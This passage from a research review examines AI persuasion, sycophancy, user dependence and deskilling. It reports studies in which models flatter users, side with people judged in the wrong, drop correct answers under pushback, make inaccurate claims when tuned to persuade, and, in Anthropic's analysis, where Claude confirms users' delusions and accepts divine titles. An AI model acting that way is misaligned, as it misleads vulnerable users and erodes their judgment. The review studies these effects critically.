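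About 81% of the claims in the earlier study were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When told to use facts, the newer version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since a model told to make up information made more false claims but changed no more minds. Accuracy may have fallen because a model that has to produce two dozen facts about a minor policy runs out of true ones.

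Participants in the 2026 experiments rarely noticed false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot.

### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

The same ability to produce relevant facts can help people give up false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (*Science*, 2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked participants to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds. Participants' belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had thought that such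 beliefs met emotional needs and would resist evidence. The finding suggests that some believers had never heard a reply to their specific reasons.

Two studies suggest that the AI's arguments mattered more than its perceived authority. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, report that the method also works when people think they are talking to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that it works despite people knowing that the adviser is an AI, not because they know.

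But arguments can also mislead. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for and against conspiracy theories. They conclude that people are by nature no harder to sway with misleading arguments from an AI than with accurate ones. Still, arguing against conspiracy theories produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the harm from arguing for them. Arguing against the theories also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while arguing for them had little effect on the posts. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, almost always refused to promote them.

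### How to tell reasons from ways around them

A fast, knowledgeable AI assistant can find the fact that answers a person's doubt, but it can also make claims faster than anyone can check them. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is about one every 23 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the point that matters to this listener, or listeners may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. A listener swayed by the number alone has stopped weighing the reasons, but the experiments can't show how often that happened.

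Comparing true claims with false ones shows whether conversations lead people towards the truth, but not whether they are thinking. Someone who has no way of knowing that a hospital statistic is made up may still reason well from it. A better test would use flaws that listeners can see for themselves. For example, the assistant could give some people six different arguments and others one argument in six different wordings. If both groups changed their minds equally, the content of the extra arguments would have made no difference.

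Researchers could also let half the participants pause and look things up before giving their final rating. If people are responding to reasons, checking should mostly preserve the effect of sound arguments and weaken the effect of unsound ones. Participants could then explain the argument in their own words and give the best reply to it. The 2026 experiments slowed the AI down, which reduced both how many claims it made and how fast it made them, so the results can't show whether people needed more time to think.

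The effect of conversation is similarly hard to isolate in the earlier study. A conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, but the conversation probably also contained more claims.

Conversation can also help people reason, depending on what it requires of them. *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) cites research on citizens' forums in which people changed their views after hearing several perspectives and having to justify their own. A chatbot that argues one side for fifteen minutes neither presents several perspectives nor makes users justify theirs. The paper adds that users may prefer validation to challenge, so they can be satisfied without having reasoned well.

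### How training on approval produces flattery

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the models to change people's minds, but flattery can develop without anyone asking for it, because developers train assistants partly on human approval. People compare two replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices and gives each reply a score. The developers then adjust the assistant to produce higher-scoring replies. If people tend to prefer agreement, agreeing with them raises the score even when they are wrong.

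A slight preference can become a strong habit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two replies are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and people choose that one 60% of the time. In the usual method, the gap s between the two scores satisfies

1 / (1 + e^(−s)) = 0.6

so s is about 0.41. If training then runs to its mathematical optimum, it multiplies the odds of the agreeing reply by e^(s/β), where β measures how strongly the training holds the assistant to its earlier behaviour. With β at 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold. An assistant that used to agree half the time would then agree about 98% of the time, although four people in ten preferred the other reply.

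Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) found that people comparing replies were more likely to prefer those that matched a user's views, and sometimes chose well-written flattery over a correct answer. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering. The company later wrote that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

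The 2025 persuasion study tested a similar process. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which reply would most change a listener's mind, then used it to choose among at least twelve candidates at each turn. With open models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Training for persuasion differs from training for approval, but both reward a listener's reaction and can reduce accuracy.

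Models' tendency to agree with users also affects factual answers. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Fanous and colleagues found that models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7% of medical and mathematical cases after the user disagreed.

### Flattering advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied flattery in personal advice. They first tested eleven AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average. One person had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The Decoder reports that the top human reply explained that visitors were meant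 to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people tested how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that either endorsed or condemned their behaviour.

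In the live conversations, people with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, where people felt 1.5 to 2 points more in the right and were 1 to 1.5 points less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of the flattered group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. People who had talked with the flattering chatbot also trusted it 8% to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

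These figures do not show the effect of flattery alone, because the researchers told the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to the paper's 2025 preprint. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people feel guilty. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison and say that people often took neutral replies as approval.

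The design is better suited to measuring detachment because each person was randomly given one of two opposite verdicts, as in the test suggested in the first section. The two groups' average ratings would have been near opposite ends of the scale if people had adopted the verdict they received, and the same if they had judged only the facts of the quarrel. The averages differed by one point out of a possible six, so the verdict influenced people but mostly didn't replace their own view.

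In one of the experiments with imagined quarrels, participants trusted the source of a reply more when they believed it was a person rather than an AI, but the reply swayed them about equally in both cases. A similar result in the conspiracy studies was reassuring because the arguments there contained evidence. In this experiment, the reply gave people little except approval, and trusting the AI less did not protect them from its influence.

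Two follow-up studies that share authors with the original make the evidence less clear, and neither repeats its main comparison. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, gave 2,610 people the same flattering chatbot and showed most of them a label above the chat. Labels warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong lowered trust in its integrity by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations. People's belief that they were in the right fell by only 0.08 to 0.09, which could be chance. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reliably reducing its influence. But the results are consistent with a reduction of up to 0.20, larger than the 0.15 they had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest, so the warnings may have helped a little.

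The other follow-up, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. In a test with 1,099 people, one flattering conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so this is not a failed replication. But it suggests that flattery has weaker effects when the alternative is neutral than when it is condemnation.

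### From one session to months of use

A single paid session can show that flattery or a stream of claims affects real people, and by how much. It may overstate the effect in ordinary life, where people can stop listening after a minute and hear other views, or understate it, because many users return every day with problems they care about. In the earlier persuasion study, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. If one such conversation a month added 10 points each time, and 40% of the total shift lasted until the next, the shift would level off at about 17 points. Nobody knows whether real conversations would keep adding as much.

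The best evidence in this group on longer use is a three-week trial of flattery by Ibrahim and colleagues, who randomly assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal decisions, including unwise ones such as neglecting sleep. Compared with the neutral group, people with the flattering chatbot felt better understood by it and reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. The gap between their readiness to consult the chatbot and their readiness to consult friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), but spent no less time with other people.

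The measures closest to detachment did not change. After three weeks, the flattered group was no more certain of its views than the neutral group, no lower in intellectual humility, and no more inclined to feel superior to the average person. This conflicts with a shorter study by Rathje and colleagues (2025). *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports that brief flattering conversations in that study made people's attitudes more extreme and certain and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes those conversations as political, and flattery may strengthen political opinions more easily than confidence in a doubtful personal decision. The effects may also wear off quickly, or the three-week questionnaires may have missed a change that people couldn't see in themselves.

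Not everyone wants to be flattered, either. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 other people try all three kinds of chatbot, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants generally rated the most flattering replies less warm than moderately supportive ones, except when the subject was a personal relationship.

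Even three weeks is short compared with years of use. The trial's chatbots also had no memory of earlier conversations, while many current assistants store what a user has told them and can bring it up again, which could strengthen the effect.

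## Records of real conversations and real work

Outside an experiment, people choose their own questions and can come back to an assistant every day for years. Companies keep records of these conversations, and hospitals keep records of how well doctors work before and after they get AI.

### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They were interested in what they call situational disempowerment, in which a person's beliefs become less accurate, her value judgments stop being her own, or her actions stop matching her values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values or what she did next. The researchers therefore looked mainly for "disempowerment potential", meaning features of a conversation that make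 such an outcome more likely. They distinguished three kinds:

- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could give the user false beliefs. In severe cases, Claude confirms a delusion, such as a government plot, or makes up information.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user hands moral judgments to Claude. In severe cases she does this systematically, for example by saying that she trusts only its ethical guidance.
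- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions or actions that ought to express her values, such as what to write to her partner. In severe cases she does so in many areas of life.

To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations that had little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Finally, software grouped similar conversations, and a model described each group without identifying anyone.

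Anthropic published the following rates. One conversation can count in more than one row.

| Kind of potential | Severe cases | Severe cases per million conversations | Moderate cases per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 1,300 | about 770 | about 4,100 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 2,100 | about 480 | about 4,800 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 6,000 | about 170 | about 8,800 |

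Although severe cases are rare, Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

The rates are shares of conversations, so they don't show what share of users were affected. Suppose a million conversations came from 100,000 users who had ten each. The 770 severe conversations could have come from 770 different people, about 1 user in 130, or from 77 people whose every conversation was severe, about 1 in 1,300. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they can't tell which is closer to the truth.

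The ratings are also uncertain. More than 95% of Opus's ratings came within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a rating of "mild" passes whether the human chose "none", "mild" or "moderate". False alarms especially distort the counts for rare categories. If Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that would account for about 500 of the 770 cases per million in the first row. The initial filter, by contrast, leads to some undercounting, because it discards slightly more than a tenth of the conversations that show moderate or severe signs. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

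### How these conversations developed

Claude distorted reality more often by agreeing too readily than by inventing facts, which was rare. It replied with words like "CONFIRMED" to users who suspected that relatives or intelligence services were watching them, or who believed that they were prophets or had solved a famous math problem. The users then built on its answers. Most groups of such conversations became more extreme as they went on, much as in the simulated spirals of Chandra and colleagues. Some users who claimed a cosmic identity cited agreement from other AI systems as further evidence. They may have made the same mistake as the man who counted six versions of one judgment as six separate confirmations.

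Conversations about values and actions mostly stayed at the same level. Users asked whether they were in the wrong, and Claude called their partners, parents or colleagues "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. When others asked what to say to someone they were attracted to, Claude wrote the whole message, sometimes telling them to wait three or four hours before sending it, and they came back for the next one. Very few users disputed Claude's moral verdicts, though slightly more questioned its advice about what to do.

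These are all potential harms, since a user who asks for a verdict may still ignore it. Sharma and colleagues therefore also looked within the conversations for signs of actual harm, such as regret or an action based on a false belief. They found such signs for reality distortion in about 480 conversations per million and for action distortion in about 180 per million, but none for value judgments. Some people who had sent messages that Claude wrote said afterwards that "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted false beliefs still held them.

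These counts leave out anyone who never returned to tell Claude what happened, but they also depend on a model's interpretation of what one person typed. Anthropic calls them reasonable but unconfirmed evidence.

### Mentors, masters and gods

Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors", which they don't regard as disempowering in themselves but expected to make disempowerment more likely. The most common was vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, which was severe in about 1 in 300 conversations. Attachment was severe in 1 in 1,200, dependence in 1 in 2,500, and authority projection in 1 in 3,900.

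Disempowerment potential was generally more common in conversations where a factor was more severe. Among the conversations with this potential, authority projection and attachment were most strongly linked to signs that it had led to actual distortion. However, the same model rated the factors and the outcomes from the same text, so an emotional or dramatic conversation might have received high ratings for both.

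Authority projection ranges from mild cases, such as telling Claude that it is the expert on some subject, to severe ones, in which the user submits to it completely. The researchers sorted 539 conversations by the role the user gave the AI. The most common role was a mentor or expert, with titles such as "Sensei". Other users called it "Master" and themselves its servant or possession, or called it "Daddy" and asked permission to eat or sleep.

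One group of users gave Claude divine or spiritual titles, including "goddess", "Lord", "Eternal One" and "Archangel Michael". They asked it for channelled messages and for permission to go to sleep. They treated what it told them about their chakras and their souls' missions as needing no verification. Some still reasoned for themselves at times, while others deferred to it entirely on major decisions, including marriage and career changes. In a related group of conversations, Claude accepted titles such as "goddess" and claimed to have a soul.

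Some of this was probably play. One of the titles was "Nyarlathotep", a god from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, and the researchers mention creative and sexual role-play in describing the "Master" group. In the second most common role overall, the user was the master and the AI the servant, the opposite of authority projection. The rate of 260 per million therefore probably overstates how often users sincerely treat Claude as a superior.

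A model also wrote the group descriptions, and Sharma and colleagues noticed that such summaries didn't always match the conversations exactly. The records are good evidence that some people address an assistant as a god, but only individual histories can establish whether they mean it and what happened to them.

### Subjects, trends and ratings

The rates varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, according to the paper, or 9.5% in the chart in Anthropic's summary. The rate was roughly 5% to 6% for health and for society and culture, but close to zero for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations.

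Education and career came up almost as often as software, and the rate there was below 1%. This doesn't mean that students are thinking for themselves, because Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. A student who has Claude solve all her physics problems could receive a rating of "none" every time. The study would therefore miss most of the losses in unaided performance found in the school and chess trials.

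Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited period, so to study trends over time the researchers instead used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase.

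A change in which conversations people choose to rate might explain it, though. Suppose that 500 of every 1,000 rated conversations are complaints about basic mistakes, and another 30 (3%) have disempowerment potential. If a better model halves the complaints, the same 30 make up 4% of the remaining 750, even though nobody's behaviour has changed. Users may also have become more willing to discuss private troubles. Sharma and colleagues can't separate these explanations.

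Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own, which is unsurprising because regret was one of the signs. Ratings stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, so a company that tracked only approval ratings would miss this problem.

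Sharma and colleagues tested whether training on people's preferences would make disempowering replies more common. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgment, generated 32 replies to each, and had a reward model select among them. The selection did not much change the share of disempowering replies. In this test, training on preferences would not have made the problem much worse, but it would not have corrected it either, even though the developers had trained the reward model to value honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness.

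The two lead researchers worked for Anthropic when they did the study, and the company holds the conversations and made the models that rated them. Anthropic has an interest in finding that its product seldom does harm. The study's unflattering details are some evidence against bias, and the researchers published their rating instructions so that others could repeat the analysis on other assistants. But outsiders can't check the ratings against the private conversations. The rates may also be quite different for other assistants, which behave differently and have different users.

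Gradual dependence on good advice would also be very hard to detect this way. Suppose a man asks Claude one question every evening, such as whether to accept an invitation or how to answer his sister, and always gets a sensible reply. After a year he may hardly decide anything alone, but the records would contain 365 separate conversations that each look harmless.

### Asking for a verdict

To detect such a change, researchers have to follow the same person over time. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) does this with chat histories that users donated. Several of the researchers also worked on the flattery experiments. They define oracle use as treating an AI as an all-knowing authority on subjective, personal questions. To measure it, they classify each message by whether the user asks the AI to supply an interpretation, judgment, decision or wording, or only to help them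 produce one.

| Task | Oracle use | Other use |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | Asking for several ways to read the text |
| Judging right and wrong | "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | Asking what would make the criticism fair or unfair |
| Choosing what to do | "What should my fitness goals be?" | Asking how to go about setting fitness goals |
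| Writing | "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | Asking for a warmer version of one's own draft |

The definition is broad. Someone who asks for a text message saying she can't make it has already decided what to do and what to say. People also ask their friends whether a manager was unfair, usually without intending to believe whatever the friend says. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they measure how people ask, not what they do with the answer.

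They first used an AI model to classify messages from two public collections of conversations by this definition. In WildChat, which contains ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, 18% of the messages they analysed fit in one of the table's two columns. The figure was 38% in ThoughtTrace, a smaller collection from 2026. The researchers had already filtered out WildChat messages with no personal or subjective element, so the 18% is not a share of all ChatGPT use.

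When people asked about beliefs (the first two rows of the table), they asked for a verdict more than 90% of the time in both collections. When they were choosing what to do or writing something, about half the messages were oracle use. In ThoughtTrace, oracle use was more common among men, people under 34 and those who used AI at least once a week.

The donated histories contained 140,834 messages that 52 Americans sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of oracle messages rose steadily over that period. Its correlation with time was 0.80, which measures how regular the rise was, not how large. Requests for decisions and interpretations grew, while requests for a range of options declined. The donors weren't typical users, since all already used ChatGPT or Claude regularly for personal matters. Assistants also improved greatly during those years, so some of the growth may have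 been a reasonable response to better answers.

Before showing the donors an analysis of their own messages, Cheng and colleagues also asked them how they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent kind of use. Donors tended to overestimate how often they asked for help with their own thinking. Of the eight kinds of use, asking for the considerations on each side of a moral question ranked second in their accounts but seventh in their messages. If people misjudge their habits this badly, their survey answers will tend to understate their reliance on AI.

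After seeing the analysis, 23 donors said they used AI more than they wanted to, 25 said about the right amount and 4 said less. When asked for one change they would make, 19 said they would rely on it less as an oracle. The analysis's wording may have encouraged these answers, because it contrasted "Tell me what to think or do" with "Help me work it out myself", and few people would be proud of the first.

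### Do people ask an AI what they wouldn't ask a person?

In a preregistered experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked 520 people to discuss a decision about work or relationships that they were unsure about. Some knew they were talking with an AI, which was GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The others believed they were talking with another participant, but it was actually one of the same models posing as a human, with delays added to make it convincing.

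Oracle messages made up 20.0% of what people sent to the AI and 11.1% of what they sent to the supposed human. Most of the difference came from requests for a decision. People seem more willing to ask an AI what to do, but the experiment can't show that their idea of AI was the only cause. A model playing a human may prompt different questions by replying differently, for example by talking about its own life. People may also feel it is rude to ask a stranger to decide for them. Oracle messages weren't unique to conversations with an AI, since 51% of people sent the supposed human at least one, compared with 65% of those who talked with an AI.

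Before the conversation, people in the AI group described AI with a metaphor, and a model rated how warm and how positive each metaphor was. People whose metaphors were one standard deviation warmer had 55% higher odds of sending at least one oracle message. For more positive metaphors, the increase was 34%. It may seem odd that warmth goes with treating AI less like a person, since people usually associate warmth with other people. Cheng and colleagues suggest that users see AI as both friendly and unusually competent, which makes it attractive as an oracle, but they didn't test that explanation. People who had already received good advice from AI might also describe it more warmly, so the metaphors may be as much a result of oracle use as a cause.

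There is better evidence that the assistant's own behaviour matters. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed 95,405 messages from the three-week trial of flattery, which assigned people to chatbots at random. Oracle messages made up 4.4% of the total with the neutral chatbot, 5.4% with the flattering one and 5.5% with the one that challenged its users. The differences from the neutral chatbot are small, but contradicting people seems to prompt about as many requests for a verdict as flattering them, perhaps because both chatbots express strong opinions about what the user should think.

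### Endoscopists before and after AI

Records of professional work can sometimes show whether people have become worse at doing a task without AI, which chat records can't. Colonoscopy records are one example. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems analyze the video and highlight suspicious spots on the screen.

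*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The 19 endoscopists, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 of these colonoscopies (28.4%) before the introduction of AI and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. These details come from *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

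HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, gives the decrease as 6.0%, which is easy to misread as a relative fall. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, so about six fewer patients in every 100 had an adenoma found. Relative to the original rate, the fall is about 21%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true change could be quite small or very large.

The endoscopists may not have caused the change. There was no comparison group of doctors who never received AI, so the season or some other trend could have affected the results. Doctors might also have used the AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, leaving patients less likely to have them for the unaided examinations. However, another review, *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging*, notes that the patients and procedures in the later period should have favoured higher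 detection. The decrease also remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences such as age and sex, although they could adjust only for what the hospitals had recorded.

Even if AI was the cause, three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The endoscopists may instead have searched the screen less carefully because they were used to the AI pointing things out. That would be a change in attention, which might recover quickly, rather than a loss of ability. In their conclusion, Budzyń and colleagues refer to a negative effect on "endoscopist behaviour", which fits either explanation.

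*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later Norwegian trial, recorded 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted colonoscopies that found a polyp (a growth of any type, including adenomas) at least 5 millimetres across.

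| Endoscopists in Pedersen and colleagues' trial | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors neither benefited clearly from AI nor got clearly worse afterwards. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI but did not measurably learn from it. As a group, they still found somewhat more polyps afterwards than before, but this gain almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues accounted for who performed each colonoscopy. The doctors who did most of the later colonoscopies had found more polyps from the start.

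This trial weakens the case for deskilling but doesn't refute it. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial also left out growths under 5 millimetres, which are probably the easiest to miss when attention slips. And since the AI hadn't helped the experienced doctors find more polyps, they may never have come to depend on it. A study by Okumura and colleagues also provides some evidence against deskilling, and the editorial about it is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*.

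Patients could benefit overall even if the Polish loss is real. When Pedersen and colleagues planned their trial, they expected AI to raise detection by about five percentage points, based on earlier studies. If AI raises detection by five points when it is on, and doctors used to it detect six points less when it is off, a clinic finds adenomas in more patients as long as it uses AI in more than about 55% of colonoscopies (6 ÷ 11). Patients would be worse off if their doctor had become used to the AI but had to work without it that day.

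## Surveys and interviews

Researchers can use surveys and interviews to ask people why they didn't check an answer, which they can't learn from chat logs or hospital records. They need to remember, though, that people have limited insight into their own reasons.

### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people in many occupations who used AI tools at work at least once a week. Nearly all used ChatGPT, and about 72% were under 35. Each person described three real tasks, and 936 examples remained after the researchers removed vague, duplicate and irrelevant ones. For instance, a nurse had asked for a leaflet for newly diagnosed diabetics, and a teacher had asked for a picture about hand-washing.

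People said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples. For each task, they also rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the AI could do it, that they could do it without AI, and that they could evaluate the AI's output. Higher confidence in the AI went with less reported critical thinking, and higher self-confidence went with more.

| Measure in Lee and colleagues' survey | Change in the odds of reporting critical thinking |
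|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI, per point | −50% |
| Confidence in one's own ability to do the task, per point | +30% |
| Confidence in evaluating the AI's output, per point | +36% |
| General tendency to reflect on one's work, per standard deviation | +68% |

Suppose a worker has a 60% chance of thinking critically about a task when her confidence in the AI is 3. By these estimates, the chance falls to about 43% when her confidence is 4 and 27% when it is 5, if nothing else changes. The two links with self-confidence are weaker and less certain.

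General trust in AI did not predict critical thinking in this survey, although it predicted accepting wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's experiments. Lee and colleagues suggest that confidence in the AI on the particular task already captures most of what general trust would explain.

Easy tasks could produce much of the pattern. Someone who asks ChatGPT to make a paragraph sound more professional may both trust the result and leave it unchecked because the job is simple. The analysis controlled for the type of task but not for its difficulty or importance. When people explained why they hadn't thought critically, 55 of the 319 mentioned trivial tasks. Many of them were being sensible under the checking rule in the section on arguments and models.

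Other explanations are more worrying. Trust in and reliance on the AI came up in 83 people's answers, and 58 people said they had trouble checking its output, for example because they didn't know the subject. Another 44 lacked time, including a sales representative who risked losing her job if she missed a daily quota. Her employer's targets contributed at least as much to her not thinking as ChatGPT did.

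"Critical thinking" also covered a wide range of activities. Before asking their questions, the researchers gave examples such as checking the tone of an email. The teacher counted noticing that her picture had no soap dispensers and asking for a new one, which is sensible but far from weighing an argument. The nurse was clearly reasoning independently when she compared her leaflet with her hospital's guidelines. More than a third of the participants similarly described checking AI output against outside sources.

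Most people also said AI reduced the effort of thinking. They reported less effort in 79% of examples for organising and summarising ideas and in 55% for evaluating them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these answers are ambiguous. People may have thought just as much with the AI's support, handed the thinking over to it, thought less, or confused mental effort in general with critical thinking.

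### Gerlich's survey

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, makes the stronger claim that using AI reduces critical thinking by encouraging people to offload mental work. He recruited 666 people in the United Kingdom through social media, surveyed them, and interviewed 50 of them. Frequent users of AI had lower critical-thinking scores. Younger people used AI more and scored lower than older people, while people with more education scored higher.

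Gerlich used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between AI use and critical thinking offloading explains. Each one-unit increase in AI use was associated with a fall of 0.42 in critical thinking. Offloading accounted for 0.25 of this, or about 60%.

The critical-thinking scores are the main weakness. The eight critical-thinking items in the questionnaire printed with Gerlich's paper ask people to rate themselves, for example on how often they compare sources and how confident they are at recognising fake news. Careless readers who overrate themselves would therefore score well. Gerlich cites the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, a test in which people analyse arguments and evidence, but the questionnaire contains no such problems. The Decoder nevertheless reported that the scores came from standardised tests, and PsyPost's *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills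 by encouraging cognitive offloading* mentioned "performance-based evaluations".

Some items also make the result hard to interpret. Four of the eight are about how people treat information or recommendations from AI, so someone who never uses AI has no obvious way to answer them. The questions on AI use give virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms as examples and don't mention chatbots. Those on offloading are about Google, smartphones and dependence on digital devices. The result may therefore reflect heavy use of technology in general more than use of assistants that reason and write for people.

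The participants were also not typical of the public, since 48% had doctorates and 22% were in top management. The paper also gives the correlation between AI use and critical thinking as −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The table meant to compare critical thinking across levels of AI use has no row for AI use. In September the journal published Gerlich's *Correction* (2025), which replaced a table that had appeared twice and stated that the conclusions were unaffected. But the results for education are still identical for two supposedly different outcomes, critical thinking and "deep thinking activities", which would be a very unlikely coincidence.

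The interviews are more informative about people's worries than about their abilities. Better-educated people more often said they cross-checked AI's answers, while one less educated participant reported having neither the time nor the skill to do so. People of all ages feared they were losing the ability to think problems through. Gerlich treats the interviews as support for his statistics, but both rest on what people believe about themselves.

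### How the same correlation could arise without harm

Gerlich writes repeatedly of AI's "impact" on critical thinking, but he questioned each participant only once. Even with perfect measurements, his data would look much the same whether AI use weakened critical thinking or people who dislike effortful thinking used AI more.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, half enjoy hard thinking and score 70 on a reasoning test, while the other half dislike it and score 50. AI has no effect on anyone's score. If 30% of the first half and 70% of the second become heavy users, the 500 heavy users will include 150 people who score 70 and 350 who score 50, for an average of 56. The 500 light users will average 64. A survey would find that heavy users score 8 points lower even though AI lowered no one's score, and a newspaper might wrongly report that AI had made them worse at reasoning.

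Researchers could try to remove the problem by comparing people who enjoy thinking to the same degree. In this example, the gap would disappear if they could tell who enjoys it. But if their questionnaire put one person in five in the wrong group, a gap of more than 5 points would remain within each group. Statistical adjustment with an imperfect measure can therefore leave most of a false effect in place.

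Mediation analysis doesn't solve this either, because the researcher has to assume the order of causes before doing the calculation. In its simplest form, the share of a link that passes through the middle variable is

r₁₂(r₂₃ − r₁₂r₁₃) / [r₁₃(1 − r₁₂²)]

where 1 is the supposed cause, 2 the middle variable, 3 the supposed result, and each r the correlation between two of them. One of Gerlich's two sets of correlations has 0.72 between AI use and offloading, −0.75 between offloading and critical thinking, and −0.68 between AI use and critical thinking. If AI use is the cause, offloading accounts for 57% of the link. If weak critical thinking is the cause, so that poor thinkers offload more and therefore use more AI, it accounts for 53%. The analysis works almost equally well backwards.

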